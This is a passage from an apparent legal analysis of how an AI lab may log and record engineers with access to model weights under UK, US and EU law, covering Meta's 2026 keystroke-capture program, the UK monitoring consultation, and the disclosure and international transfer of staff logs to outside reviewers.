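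A lab could therefore try to base all its recording on crime prevention and skip the balancing test. This would be risky for routine logs, because they also serve to catch honest mistakes and show reviewers that controls work, purposes that have little to do with crime. Crime prevention also would not justify recording whole desktops if recording at the gateway protected the weights about as well. It seems better to rely on ordinary legitimate interests for routine logging and on the crime provision once something points to theft. The act also treats detecting crime as a compatible new purpose for existing data, so an investigator could check an engineer's building-entry records if the check was necessary.

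The choice of legal basis also affects behavior scoring. The act relaxed the rules on automated decisions, so employers may now let software alone make significant decisions about people if they inform the person, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. A lab in London could therefore let its software suspend an engineer's access for several days, whereas in Munich a person would generally have to make that decision. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, and an employer that relies on a recognized legitimate interest may not let software make significant decisions alone. If the lab bases its scoring on crime prevention, which is one such interest, a person has to decide on any suspension.

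The act confirmed that an employer answering an access request has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search. This helps a lab with hundreds of hours of recordings, but it would be unlikely to excuse the lab from finding the one session that led it to dismiss someone.

### Intercepting communications on the lab's own network

A separate law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, applies when an employer captures the content of communications over a network. Intercepting communications without lawful authority is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. An employer that controls a private network does not commit this crime by intercepting messages on it, but the sender or recipient can sue if the employer had no lawful authority.

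The act's definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a machine, so an engineer's commands to a weight server may count. Interception also includes reading messages that the system stores after delivery. A level 1 access log falls outside the act because it does not reveal the content of any communication.

Regulations from 2018 give employers the authority they need to intercept communications for ordinary business monitoring, including to prevent or detect crime and to investigate unauthorized use of a network. The communications must be relevant to the business, the employer must provide the network at least partly for its business, and it must have made all reasonable efforts to tell users that it may intercept their communications.

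Recording at the gateway easily meets these conditions if the lab has told its engineers about it, since commands to a weight server are business communications. Recording a whole desktop, including mail and chat, does not meet them as well. An employer may look at a message to find out whether it concerns the business, but the regulations do not authorize it to keep a record of private messages. If a colleague in Munich writes to a London engineer about his illness and the lab records the message, the colleague might be able to sue as the sender. The lab could reply that it recorded a screen and not a transmission, but that defense is uncertain because the act also covers messages stored on the system.

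A lab can meet the notice requirement and still monitor covertly. It can tell all staff in advance that it may intercept communications if it suspects theft, then do so without warning the suspect. This is consistent with the ICO's guidance that employers should describe in their policies when covert monitoring might take place.

The protection from criminal liability covers only networks that the employer controls. If a keylogger captures the password to an engineer's private mailbox and an analyst uses it to read her mail, the analyst is probably committing a crime.

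### The six engineers in London

No UK court or regulator appears to have applied these rules to weight access, but the results for the six engineers should be close to those in Munich. Logging on the weight servers and recording at the gateway would probably be lawful. Logging keystrokes on laptops and recording desktops with private programs would probably be unlawful.

The procedure differs much more. The lab may need months to reach an agreement in Munich, but in London it can write the impact assessment, ask the six for their views, issue a notice and start, perhaps within a few weeks. If the lab finds an unexplained copy of its weights, it can add monitoring in London without asking a council or a conciliation board, although it still has to do the impact assessment.

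Suppose one of the six copies a model late at night for no apparent reason. The head of security can preserve the logs, and if they don't show why she did it, senior management can authorize a short covert recording of her work device. The recording should avoid her personal email. If she is innocent, she can ask for a copy of the recording.

Sending the logs to San Francisco requires additional safeguards if the London office belongs to a separate UK company, because the ICO treats sending data to a parent company abroad as a restricted transfer. If the London engineers work directly for the American company, sending data to a colleague there is not a restricted transfer.

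### The government's 2026 consultation

UK staff lack a collective say over monitoring, but that may change. From July 8 to September 30, 2026, the government consulted on new rules for workplace monitoring. The government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) defines workplace monitoring technologies as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyze information about workers and their activities, or to make decisions based on it. The definition covers all five levels of logging, including a simple access log, whether or not the system uses AI. The proposals apply to England, Wales and Scotland, but not Northern Ireland.

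The document contains no exemption for security monitoring. It mentions security only as one purpose and potential benefit of monitoring, and includes a question about whether employers use monitoring technology to meet legal requirements, for example on fraud. A lab therefore cannot assume that new rules would exempt logs kept to protect model weights.

The government proposed eight principles, which would apply whichever option it chooses:

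1. Purpose and rationale: The employer explains which problem the technology addresses.
2. Transparency and understanding: Workers get clear information, for example in a short briefing, and not only a privacy notice.
3. Worker engagement and voice: The employer involves workers or their representatives, perhaps by piloting the system with a small group.
4. Fairness and equality: The employer checks whether the system disadvantages some groups, such as part-time or disabled workers.
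5. Necessity, proportionality and privacy: The employer considers less intrusive measures and prevents gradual expansion.
6. Human oversight and accountability: A manager looks at the context before acting on an alert, and workers can appeal.
7. Dignity and wellbeing: The employer considers the effects on mental health.
8. Accuracy, reliability and review: The employer regularly checks whether the system works and is still necessary.

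Most of this restates data protection and employment law or the ICO's advice, but the fourth principle could be of practical use to a lab. If an engineer works at night because of a disability, or connects at odd hours around childcare, software that learns what is normal from her colleagues will classify her activity as unusual.

The government offered three options and said it might also do nothing. Option A is a statutory code of practice with supporting guidance. Breaking the code would not be unlawful in itself, but employment tribunals would take it into account. If a worker won a claim such as unfair dismissal and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could adjust compensation by up to 25 percent. One example in the document is an employer that introduces keystroke logging without properly explaining it and later uses the data to dismiss someone.

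Under option B, employers would legally have to consult and negotiate with a trade union or elected representatives before introducing monitoring technology, and possibly before changing it significantly. They would have to seek agreement but would not always have to reach it. Option C is non-binding guidance.

The case for acting relies partly on weak figures. The government cited a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organizations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five employers in the ICO's 2023 research. But the government acknowledged that estimates since the pandemic range from 20 to 85 percent, probably because researchers define monitoring differently.

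### What unions and employers want

Unions want the duty to consult. In its response, *Make Work Pay*, the TUC, the national federation of trade unions, pointed out that the government's own plan had promised consultation and negotiation on surveillance technology "at a minimum." It cited a 2020 survey by the union Prospect, in which more than 70 percent of 7,500 members had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is six years old and was not specifically about monitoring.

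The Communication Workers Union (CWU, 2026) strongly supports option B and sees a code only as a supplement. It wants consultation before employers decide what to buy, and it wants employers to share their impact assessments with unions. It accepts that monitoring can help with security and fraud prevention, but calls positive examples the exception. Its evidence comes from the postal, telecoms, tech and financial sectors, where it says employers often use monitoring mainly to intensify work. This evidence is a good reason for rules on productivity software but a weaker reason for rules on guarded servers, although an employer could use a command log both for security and to intensify work.

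In its *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, the British Retail Consortium (BRC) called option B the most burdensome of the three and said it was unclear when the duty would apply, since monitoring tools change so quickly. It also conceded that guidance alone would give "rogue employers" little incentive to change. According to the BRC, the government had originally planned to present the code as its lead proposal.

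In *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, Morrison Foerster lawyers Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026) asked whether the proposals would bring clarity or simply add complexity. The government lists added complexity as a possible drawback of a code, because employers would have to read it alongside the ICO's guidance and existing law.

The government had apparently not responded to the consultation by early December 2026. On December 3, Hodge (2026) reported growing fears that employers were too quick to use technology to mine workers' personal information (*UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*).

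### What each option would change for the lab

Guidance alone would change little for a lab that already follows the ICO's advice. It might be most useful if the government included a worked example about security logs.

A statutory code would matter mostly after an unfair dismissal. Suppose the lab dismisses one of the London engineers because of a false alert, and a tribunal awards her £200,000. The tribunal could add up to £50,000 if the lab had never explained its scoring software to staff. Large awards will become more likely because the Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to remove the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal in January 2027. If the engineer had copied the model and the dismissal was fair, there would be no award to increase. A contractor would benefit less from the code because only employees can claim unfair dismissal.

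Under a duty to consult, the lab would have to negotiate with staff representatives about what it records and who sees it before it recorded anything. The six engineers, or the whole London office, might have to elect those representatives. The government asked whether the process should have a time limit of one, three or six months. It also asked whether the duty should cover all monitoring or only high-risk systems, such as continuous or real-time monitoring. A duty limited to high-risk systems would probably cover session recording but might not cover the access log.

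The lab could probably still go ahead if the representatives refused. The government stressed that employers remain responsible for operational decisions, although it asked whether some high-risk monitoring should require agreement. It suggested that tribunals could award employees compensation if an employer failed to consult, as they do in collective redundancies, where awards can reach 180 days' pay per person. It also asked whether employers should have to suspend a system until they had consulted properly. For a lab, a suspension could be worse than the payment, as with an injunction in Munich.

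The BRC's objection about the trigger is serious for security software, whose detection rules may change every week. Parliament could exempt routine updates, as the sample agreement for Munich does. It would also have to decide what happens in an emergency, since the document does not discuss urgent or covert monitoring. A lab could not realistically consult a suspect's colleagues about secretly recording her. A sensible duty would let the two sides agree on that procedure in advance, as in Munich.

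The proposals would not take effect quickly. They are not part of the Employment Rights Act 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies*, and option B would need a new act of Parliament. A lab designing its London logs now could still consult the six engineers voluntarily, which the ICO already expects, and record their objections and its answers.

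## United States law and Meta's keystroke capture program of 2026

The 14 engineers in San Francisco have less legal protection than their colleagues in London and Munich. No federal law requires a private employer to show that monitoring is necessary or to weigh it against employees' interests. Employers only have to avoid certain prohibited practices, and they can comply with most of these prohibitions by notifying employees. California's rules are stricter than those in the rest of the country but looser than Europe's. Meta relied on this freedom when it began recording its US employees' keystrokes in April 2026, but it had to stop within ten weeks.

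### Consent and business exceptions in federal wiretap law

Intercepting communications is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the people affected can sue. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, intercepting means using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, and contents means information about its substance or meaning. The definition of contents also included who was communicating and the fact that they had done so, until Congress deleted those words in 1986. An access log therefore falls outside the statute.

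The federal ban on interception can cover commands and recordings of messages, because an "electronic communication" is almost any transfer of data over a network. The easiest way to comply is to get consent. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) allows a private company to intercept a communication if one party agreed beforehand, unless the company does so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. If an engineer accepts a monitoring policy, her consent is therefore enough under federal law to cover the messages other people send her. American courts generally accept such consent even if she could lose her job by refusing, whereas European regulators reject it for that reason.

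An employee's consent to monitoring covers only what the policy describes. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a saleswoman had agreed to let her employer monitor sales calls, and a supervisor listened while a friend asked her about a job interview elsewhere. The appeals court held that she had consented to monitoring of a personal call only until the listener could tell it was personal. A lab that tells engineers it records activity on the servers holding model weights could not use that notice to justify recording their email.

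A company that runs its own communication service may also intercept messages on it when this is necessary to protect its "rights or property," and model weights are valuable enough to count. The same clause restricts random monitoring only by companies that offer voice services to the public. Another exception covers telephone equipment used in the ordinary course of business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Electronic, Mechanical, or Other Device"* notes that appeals courts disagree about how far this exception covers telephone extensions, so a lab does better to rely on consent.

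The statute may cover keylogging, the most intrusive technique, less than any other. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in California dismissed a wiretap charge against a man who had attached a keylogger to a coworker's computer. The judge reasoned that signals traveling from a keyboard to its own computer did not affect interstate commerce. The decision does not bind other judges, but no lab can assume that federal law forbids keyloggers.

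### Notice laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware

Three states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York employers must give new employees a written notice, get their acknowledgment, and post the notice where staff can see it. Connecticut requires a written notice and a posted one, except when the employer reasonably believes that employees are breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence. Delaware employers must either give a single notice that the employee acknowledges or give notice each day the employee uses the company's email or internet.

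Fines reach $3,000 per violation for repeat offenders in New York and Connecticut, and $100 in Delaware, all small amounts for a large AI company. None of the three laws limits how much an employer may record once it has given notice. New York and Delaware exempt system maintenance that manages the volume of traffic without targeting individuals. That exemption might cover a general output limit, but not a log that names the person who ran each command.

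### California's stronger limits

California's wiretap law generally requires the consent of everyone in a communication. If the lab records an engineer's whole desktop, her consent does not cover the friend or the Munich colleague who writes to her, and each of them could claim $5,000 per violation. The lab could argue, as in London, that it recorded a screen and not a transmission, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. Recording at the gateway largely avoids the dispute, because the only parties to that communication are the engineer and the lab's own server.

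California's constitution also protects privacy, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994) that people can enforce this right against private organizations. They must show a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion, and the organization can defend itself by citing a legitimate competing interest. Employers can weaken employees' expectation of privacy by giving notice of monitoring. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), the court held that an executive who had signed a monitoring policy could not reasonably expect privacy even on a company computer he kept at home.

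Employers that gave no notice can also win if they kept the monitoring narrow. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a home for abused children hid a camera in an office because someone was using a computer there at night to view pornography. The two women who worked in the office by day were not suspects, and the employer never recorded them. The court agreed that the camera had intruded on their privacy, but not seriously enough for them to win. A lab that secretly recorded one account for a week after an unexplained copy would have a similar defense, though it would find it much harder to defend secretly recording all 14 engineers for a year.

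The California Consumer Privacy Act, which has applied fully to employees' data since 2023, comes closest to the GDPR. A company must tell staff what it collects and why, and may collect, use and keep only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to that purpose. An engineer can ask the lab to give her a copy of her logs or delete them, though the lab may keep what it reasonably needs for security. The act does not require a legal basis for each use, and it leaves most enforcement to the state.

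Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require companies to complete a risk assessment before starting certain activities, including using sensitive information and using software to infer an employee's reliability or behavior from systematic observation. Sensitive information includes health, union membership and the content of messages not meant for the company. Whole-desktop recording and most behavior scoring would therefore need an assessment, while a plain access log might not. Companies that were already doing these activities before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. From January 2027, a company that lets software effectively replace human judgment in suspensions or dismissals must also tell staff beforehand and generally offer them a way to opt out or appeal.

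California lawmakers have proposed further limits on employers. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. AB 1221, which would have required 30 days' notice of new surveillance tools, stalled in committee that year. AB 1331, on surveillance in break rooms and other private spaces, passed the Assembly in 2025 but not the Senate. Any bill that had not passed when the two-year session closed on August 31, 2026 lapsed. A lab whose engineers connect to the weights from home should check the outcome of AB 1331.

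### Staff who organize or report risks

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on this activity or give the impression that it does. A lab is on fairly safe legal ground if it introduced logging for security and applies it to everyone. The lab has probably broken the law if it adds recording because engineers have started a petition, or if a manager searches old recordings for the word "union."

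In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed a stricter approach, under which the Board would presume intrusive monitoring unlawful if it tended to deter organizing. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. Without a union, the 14 engineers have no right to negotiate over the lab's logs. If they formed one, the lab would generally have to bargain over new monitoring, but it could impose the monitoring after a genuine deadlock.

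California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives some AI lab staff more specific protection. The act applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, including by insiders. This gives them another reason to log access, but the act does not require any particular kind of log.

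The act forbids a developer to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, if those employees are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause for the report, and they can make it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. Many engineers with weight access do not assess risks as part of their job, so the act may not cover them. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

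Detailed logs can defeat that anonymity. Suppose one of the 14 discovers that the lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run. She opens the test file on Tuesday evening, and an anonymous report quoting it arrives on Wednesday morning. If the access log shows that only three people opened the file that week, the lab can guess who wrote the report. A recording of her desktop might show her typing it.

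SB 53 does not specify whether a lab may search its logs to identify an employee who made a report. Such a search would be hard to reconcile with the duty to offer an anonymous channel, and it would be damaging evidence if the lab later dismissed her. She would only have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The lab should host the channel outside every recorded system and forbid analysts to search for whoever used it. The law protects reports to certain recipients but does not cover publishing weights, so an engineer whom a recruiter persuades to leak a model for the sake of transparency could not rely on it.

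### What Meta recorded and why it stopped

Meta announced its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to staff in April 2026. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites on US employees' computers, and took occasional screenshots, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted to use the data to train AI agents to operate computers as people do. It was also planning to lay off 10 percent of its workforce, and some employees feared they were training their replacements.

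Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quoted replies that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, gave to worried staff. He told them that they could not opt out on a company laptop, and that anyone concerned about personal Gmail might be better off not opening it there. He answered "the usual kind?" when someone asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through.

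Meta did not install MCI in Europe. Carolan (2026) wrote in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* that EU privacy law does not permit this kind of monitoring. Meta defended the program in a statement to her, saying that agents need real examples of people using computers, that safeguards protected sensitive content, and that it used the data for no other purpose.

MCI excluded computers in Europe but not messages that Europeans sent to US staff. On May 29, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that MCI collected data from more than 200 apps and websites and captured emails and direct messages sent to US staff from anywhere in the world. Meta replied that it had installed the tool only on US devices, had notified employees abroad, and was interested in how people use computers, not in what was on their screens. It had also told staff that it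 "dissociated" the data from their identities, so it could not find or delete one person's records. Reuters described deletion as a European requirement, but employees in California have a similar right, with more exceptions.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, argued that even limited or indirect capture of European employees' data could violate the GDPR. People had written the captured messages to do their jobs, and she considered feeding them into an AI model incompatible with that purpose. She expected a dispute over whether the capture was incidental or amounted to monitoring. NOYB campaigns against Meta's use of personal data and is not a neutral party, but Meta confirmed the capture she objected to in its own document for staff.

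One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyze MCI's log files and concluded that Meta had attached the tool to its existing data security software. By her account, this gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, copied text and the times computers slept and woke, and MCI stored this data unencrypted. Colleagues replicated her analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the details.

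More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). On June 2, Meta relaxed the program in a memo described in Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). Staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. A smaller group could opt out entirely, according to Quartz's *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking* (2026).

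A security flaw then exposed the program's data inside the company. Meta discovered the flaw on June 18, but its first patch did not secure the data, as Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* reported. A June 22 security notice listed 45,000 exposed database tables, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Anyone at Meta could open the tables, which held private conversations, performance data and full transcripts. One employee pointed out internally that thousands of people had viewed tax and medical records on their work computers, as Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) reported. Meta had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed the data, but it paused the program on June 22.

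By mid-September Meta had neither restarted nor cancelled MCI, and it indicated that participation would be voluntary if the program resumed. Business Standard noted that Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings. Meta does not appear to have restarted the program since.

Early reports disagreed about what Meta had told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU. The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reported that Meta had assured the regulator that it did not monitor European staff. But the regulator's spokesperson told Reuters only that neither EU employees' data nor screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose," which leaves open the possibility that the tool collects both incidentally. The Next Web added on June 1 that the regulator had not opened a formal investigation,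 and the regulator does not seem to have announced one since.

The Data Protection Commission has, however, objected to a closely related practice, training AI models on private communications. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, called this a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. Several technology companies that had planned to train on messages their users' AI agents could read have promised the regulator not to. The statement does not name Meta or mention employees. Still, the regulator's concern for people who write to someone without knowing that an agent is also reading the messages would apply equally to a Dublin employee who messages a colleague in California whose activity is recorded.

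### What carries over to security logs

Security recording would also capture Europeans' messages. If the example lab records whole desktops in San Francisco, it will collect what the 60 people in Munich write to the San Francisco engineers, and it should plan on the GDPR applying to those messages even though an American team made the recording. Sardeli's objection about purpose is weaker for security recording, because protecting a company's systems is closer to the reason for running them than training a model is. But the lab would still have difficulty showing that it needs the messages at all.

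The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) attributed the leak to a permissions error, not an outside attack. If a lab made the same mistake with session recordings, it would expose private conversations and also show a would-be thief on the staff how engineers reach the weights, which commands work and perhaps which alerts never fire. Meta took four days to pause collection after discovering the flaw, which would be a long delay in that situation. Recordings of weight access need encryption and a very short list of viewers, and the lab needs a way to stop recording quickly without switching off its access log.

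Unlike a bank or a supermarket, an AI lab may also be tempted to reuse security recordings of its staff, because recordings of its best engineers at work could help it train agents to do research. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reported that Meta described MCI as an extension of the monitoring it already did on company devices, and a lab with years of security recordings could reason the same way. Reusing them for training would breach the GDPR's purpose rules unless the lab found a separate justification. In California, the lab would need at least a new notice and probably a risk assessment. A lab should rule out training on the recordings in its first notice, because staff who suspect this use will have reason to resist even the logs that protect the weights.

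Other parts of the Meta case do not apply to a lab guarding model weights. Meta wanted a large sample of ordinary computer use, whereas the lab needs records of a few people on a few servers. Meta could let people pause the recording because a training set can do without half an hour of someone's day, but a lab cannot allow pauses in a security log, since a thief could copy a model during one. The lab also cannot remove identities, as Meta said it did, because it needs to know who made the copy.

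### The 14 engineers in San Francisco

No US court appears to have ruled on weight-access logs, but the lab can be fairly confident that the access log, the command log and recording at the gateway are lawful. It needs a clear notice that names the systems and techniques, a signed acknowledgment, and a retention period it can defend as proportionate. It could have all of this in place within days. If it later opens a New York office, the same notice would need only small changes.

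Recording whole desktops, or every keystroke on a laptop, is not clearly illegal in California. A lab might accept the risk of lawsuits from outside correspondents and write the risk assessment, but it would gain little security and would bring messages from Munich and London into an archive that European law may govern. Recording all 24 people at the gateway is simpler. It also keeps complaints to the attorney general and conversations about a union out of the recordings, provided the engineers write them outside the gateway.

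US and German law differ most once the lab suspects someone. If one of the 14 copies a model late at night, the lab can examine her recordings at once and start recording her work device if its policy said it might. It does not need the documented suspicion that German judges require. It can also dismiss her without proving theft, because most employment in California is at will, so either side can end it at any time for any lawful reason. An engineer whom the software flags by mistake therefore has much less protection than a colleague in Munich, unless she can show that the alert was a pretext for punishing a safety report or organizing. The lab could narrow that gap by promising all 24 people a hearing before any dismissal.

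## Giving identifiable logs to an outside reviewer

Under the GDPR, a lab that may lawfully keep a log also needs a justification for giving it to someone else, because the regulation's definition of data use includes "disclosure by transmission" alongside recording and storage. Suppose a reviewer asks the example lab for a year of access logs and command logs on all 24 people with weight access, names included. Most of the legal difficulty concerns the ten in Munich and London, because US law puts few conditions on what an employer shows an auditor.

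### The steps before a disclosure

The lab first has to determine whether the reviewer is a processor or a controller. A security firm is a processor if the lab specifies the checks and selects the data. The lab then needs a contract that binds the firm to the lab's instructions, but generally no further legal basis, because the firm works on the lab's behalf. A firm that decides which evidence it needs is a controller. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) classes accountants who audit a company's books as controllers for this reason.

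Outsiders value a review for its independence, and a reviewer that examines only what the lab tells it to is not very independent. A lab that advertises its auditor as independent will therefore have trouble claiming that the same firm is a processor, which handles personal data only on the lab's instructions. The lab should plan on the stricter rules for controllers.

Those rules require a legal basis for the disclosure, usually legitimate interests. The lab has an interest in proving that its security works, and it may also rely on a third party's interest, such as the reviewer's in reaching a sound conclusion. It is harder to show that disclosing names is necessary. If the reviewer wants to know whether anyone copied weights without approval, the lab can replace names with the same codes in the log and the list of approvals, and the reviewer can compare the two without learning any names.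 Names become necessary when the log and the list don't match, or when the reviewer has reason to doubt that a code belongs to a real employee whom the lab has screened.

The lab must also check that the review fits the purpose for which it made the log. If it announced from the start that it would use the log for outside reviews, as the sample agreement for Munich does, the review fits. For older logs that it collected only to detect theft, the lab has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what staff could expect, how sensitive the data is, how the review could affect the people in it and which safeguards apply. Checking whether theft detection works is closely linked to detecting theft, but a study of how AI researchers spend their evenings is not, even if the same evaluator uses the same log.

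Recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that a compatible new use needs no new legal basis. A lab shouldn't rely on this, because recitals are not binding and a reviewer who is a controller needs its own legal basis regardless.

The lab's privacy notice must cover the disclosure and any transfer outside the EU. The notice may only need to say "external security auditors", but an engineer who asks has a right to know the specific firm, as the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in 2023 in a case about the Austrian postal service. A reviewer who is a controller must also inform the engineers, normally within a month, unless they already have the information. The easiest way to ensure they do is to put the reviewer's details in the lab's notice.

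### The Workday case

In Munich, the disclosure must also stay within the works agreement. In a dispute over Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, German courts had to decide what follows when an employer goes beyond such an agreement. The plaintiff was a programmer who chaired the company's works council, according to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21 (A)* (2022). In 2017, the corporate group introduced Workday throughout the group, and the company copied staff data to its parent company's server in the United States.

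The company's agreement with the council for the test phase allowed it to send only listed data, such as names, personnel numbers, starting dates, places of work and work email addresses. The company also sent the plaintiff's salary, home address, date of birth, marital status, social security number and tax number, according to the law firm FGvW's *Employee's claim for damages due to employer's data protection violation*. He argued that invented data would have been enough for a test and sought €3,000 in damages.

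In *MK v K GmbH* (December 19, 2024), a case referred by the Federal Labor Court, the CJEU confirmed that works agreements must meet the GDPR's necessity test. The court accepted that an employer and a works council know the workplace and are usually well placed to decide which data is necessary. But they may not make compromises for economic or practical reasons that undermine employee protection. National courts must disregard any clause that fails the test.

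On May 8, 2025, the Federal Labor Court awarded the plaintiff €200 because the company had not needed to send the additional data and he had suffered damage by losing control over it. He may well have lost money overall, since the order in the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21* left him with fourteen-fifteenths of the costs of both appeals and all the costs of the first trial. As FGvW pointed out, the court never examined the agreement itself because he stopped arguing at the hearing that the listed data was unnecessary too.

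According to the ruling's guiding principles, printed in the German law journal Betriebs-Berater (2025), if a works agreement lists the data exhaustively, an employer normally cannot claim that it needed to send more. The list of fields in the Munich agreement therefore limits what can be sent, and a judge would probably treat a list of permitted recipients the same way. A lab that agreed to give reviewers coded extracts and then sent an evaluator everyone's names would repeat the company's mistake.

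The other principle is that an employer may use real data for a test only if dummy data is not enough. An auditor can test the lab's alerts without anyone's logs by logging in with a test account, copying a fake model and checking whether an alert goes off.

The CJEU's ruling also means that the council's approval does not fully protect the lab. If the council approved sending an evaluator a year of logs with names, any of the four engineers could still argue in court that the evaluator didn't need them. Four awards of €200 would be a small expense for an AI company, but the engineers could also ask the court to stop the disclosures.

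### Staff names in an access log

The CJEU has come closest to ruling on access logs in *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish case about a bank. J.M., an employee and customer of the bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. After losing his job, he wrote to the bank on May 29, 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, and asked who had looked, when and why.

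The bank explained that employees had opened J.M.'s file because its internal audit department was checking for a possible conflict of interest. J.M. had advised a customer to whom someone with the same surname owed money, and the department wanted to know whether he was the debtor. There turned out to be no conflict, but the bank refused to name the employees, because their names were their personal data.

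The Court largely agreed with the bank. J.M. was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but he had no general right to the names of the employees who ran them. Employees who act on their employer's instructions are not "recipients" whom the employer has to disclose, and a log that identifies them contains their personal data as well as his. He could obtain the names only if they were essential for exercising his own rights, and even then the employees' rights had to be considered. Since he mainly doubted the bank's explanation, the Court directed him to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs to investigate a complaint.

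J.M. was asking about his own data, and an outside reviewer has no such right of access. Both sides can still use the Court's reasoning in an argument about names. The engineers can point out that the Court wanted companies to choose, wherever possible, a way of giving information that does not infringe other people's rights. A reviewer can reply that the Court did not rule out disclosing names but asked whether they were essential, and that it left room for an authority to see information the complainant could not.

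Under the ruling, an engineer who learns that an auditor has watched her sessions can also ask the lab when and why it happened. She can learn the name of the audit firm, because an outside firm is a recipient of her data, but probably not the names of the people there who watched.

### Sending logs abroad

Logs from Munich need a legal route for the transfer if they go to a separate organization outside the EU. This applies whether the lab emails a file to California or lets someone there log in and read it. The National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Guidelines Clarifying What Constitutes International Data Transfer* lists model contracts, binding rules within a corporate group and certification among the possible safeguards.

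The simplest way to send logs to a reviewer in the United States is under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The European Commission accepts that American companies protect data adequately if they certify that they follow the framework's rules. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. Only organizations that fall under the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can join, which generally excludes nonprofits. A nonprofit evaluator would have to sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses instead. The lab and the evaluator must then assess whether American law, especially surveillance law, would keep the evaluator from honoring the clauses.

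The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as explicit consent or a lawsuit. Regulators read them narrowly, and they are poorly suited to an annual review.

If the lab already stores the Munich logs in San Francisco, it needs a legal mechanism for that transfer, at least if the Munich office belongs to a separate company. Passing the logs to an American evaluator is then an onward transfer. The standard contractual clauses allow this if the evaluator accepts equivalent obligations, so the lab cannot avoid the GDPR by moving the data to headquarters first. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without a valid safeguard.

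The UK has its own versions of these tools, including an extension of the framework and a separate model contract. A lab can usually cover its London office with an addendum to the contract it uses for its Munich office.

If a foreign court or authority orders the lab to hand over logs, Article 48 of the GDPR makes the order enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Article 48 does not rule out other grounds for the transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain that a company receiving such an order needs both a legal basis for the disclosure and a transfer route, as it would for any other recipient.

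Suppose a US agency orders the Munich subsidiary to produce its engineers' logs. Without a suitable international agreement, the order does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. The subsidiary could still conclude that it has a legitimate interest in cooperating and find a valid way to transfer the logs to the US, but it has to do that analysis itself. If the agency instead sends the order to the parent company in San Francisco and the parent asks for the logs, the subsidiary still needs both a legitimate interest and a valid way to transfer them.

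Article 48 does not protect the lab from the foreign authority. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it. A lab can therefore be unable to obey an American order without breaking European law. It can reduce the risk by keeping the Munich logs in Munich and sending only alerts to San Francisco, although American courts sometimes order parent companies to obtain documents from subsidiaries they control.

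Article 48 applies only to orders from courts and administrative authorities outside the EU. A lab therefore cannot cite it to refuse a private evaluator, who has no power to issue orders, or the EU's AI Office.

### Three reviewers for the example lab

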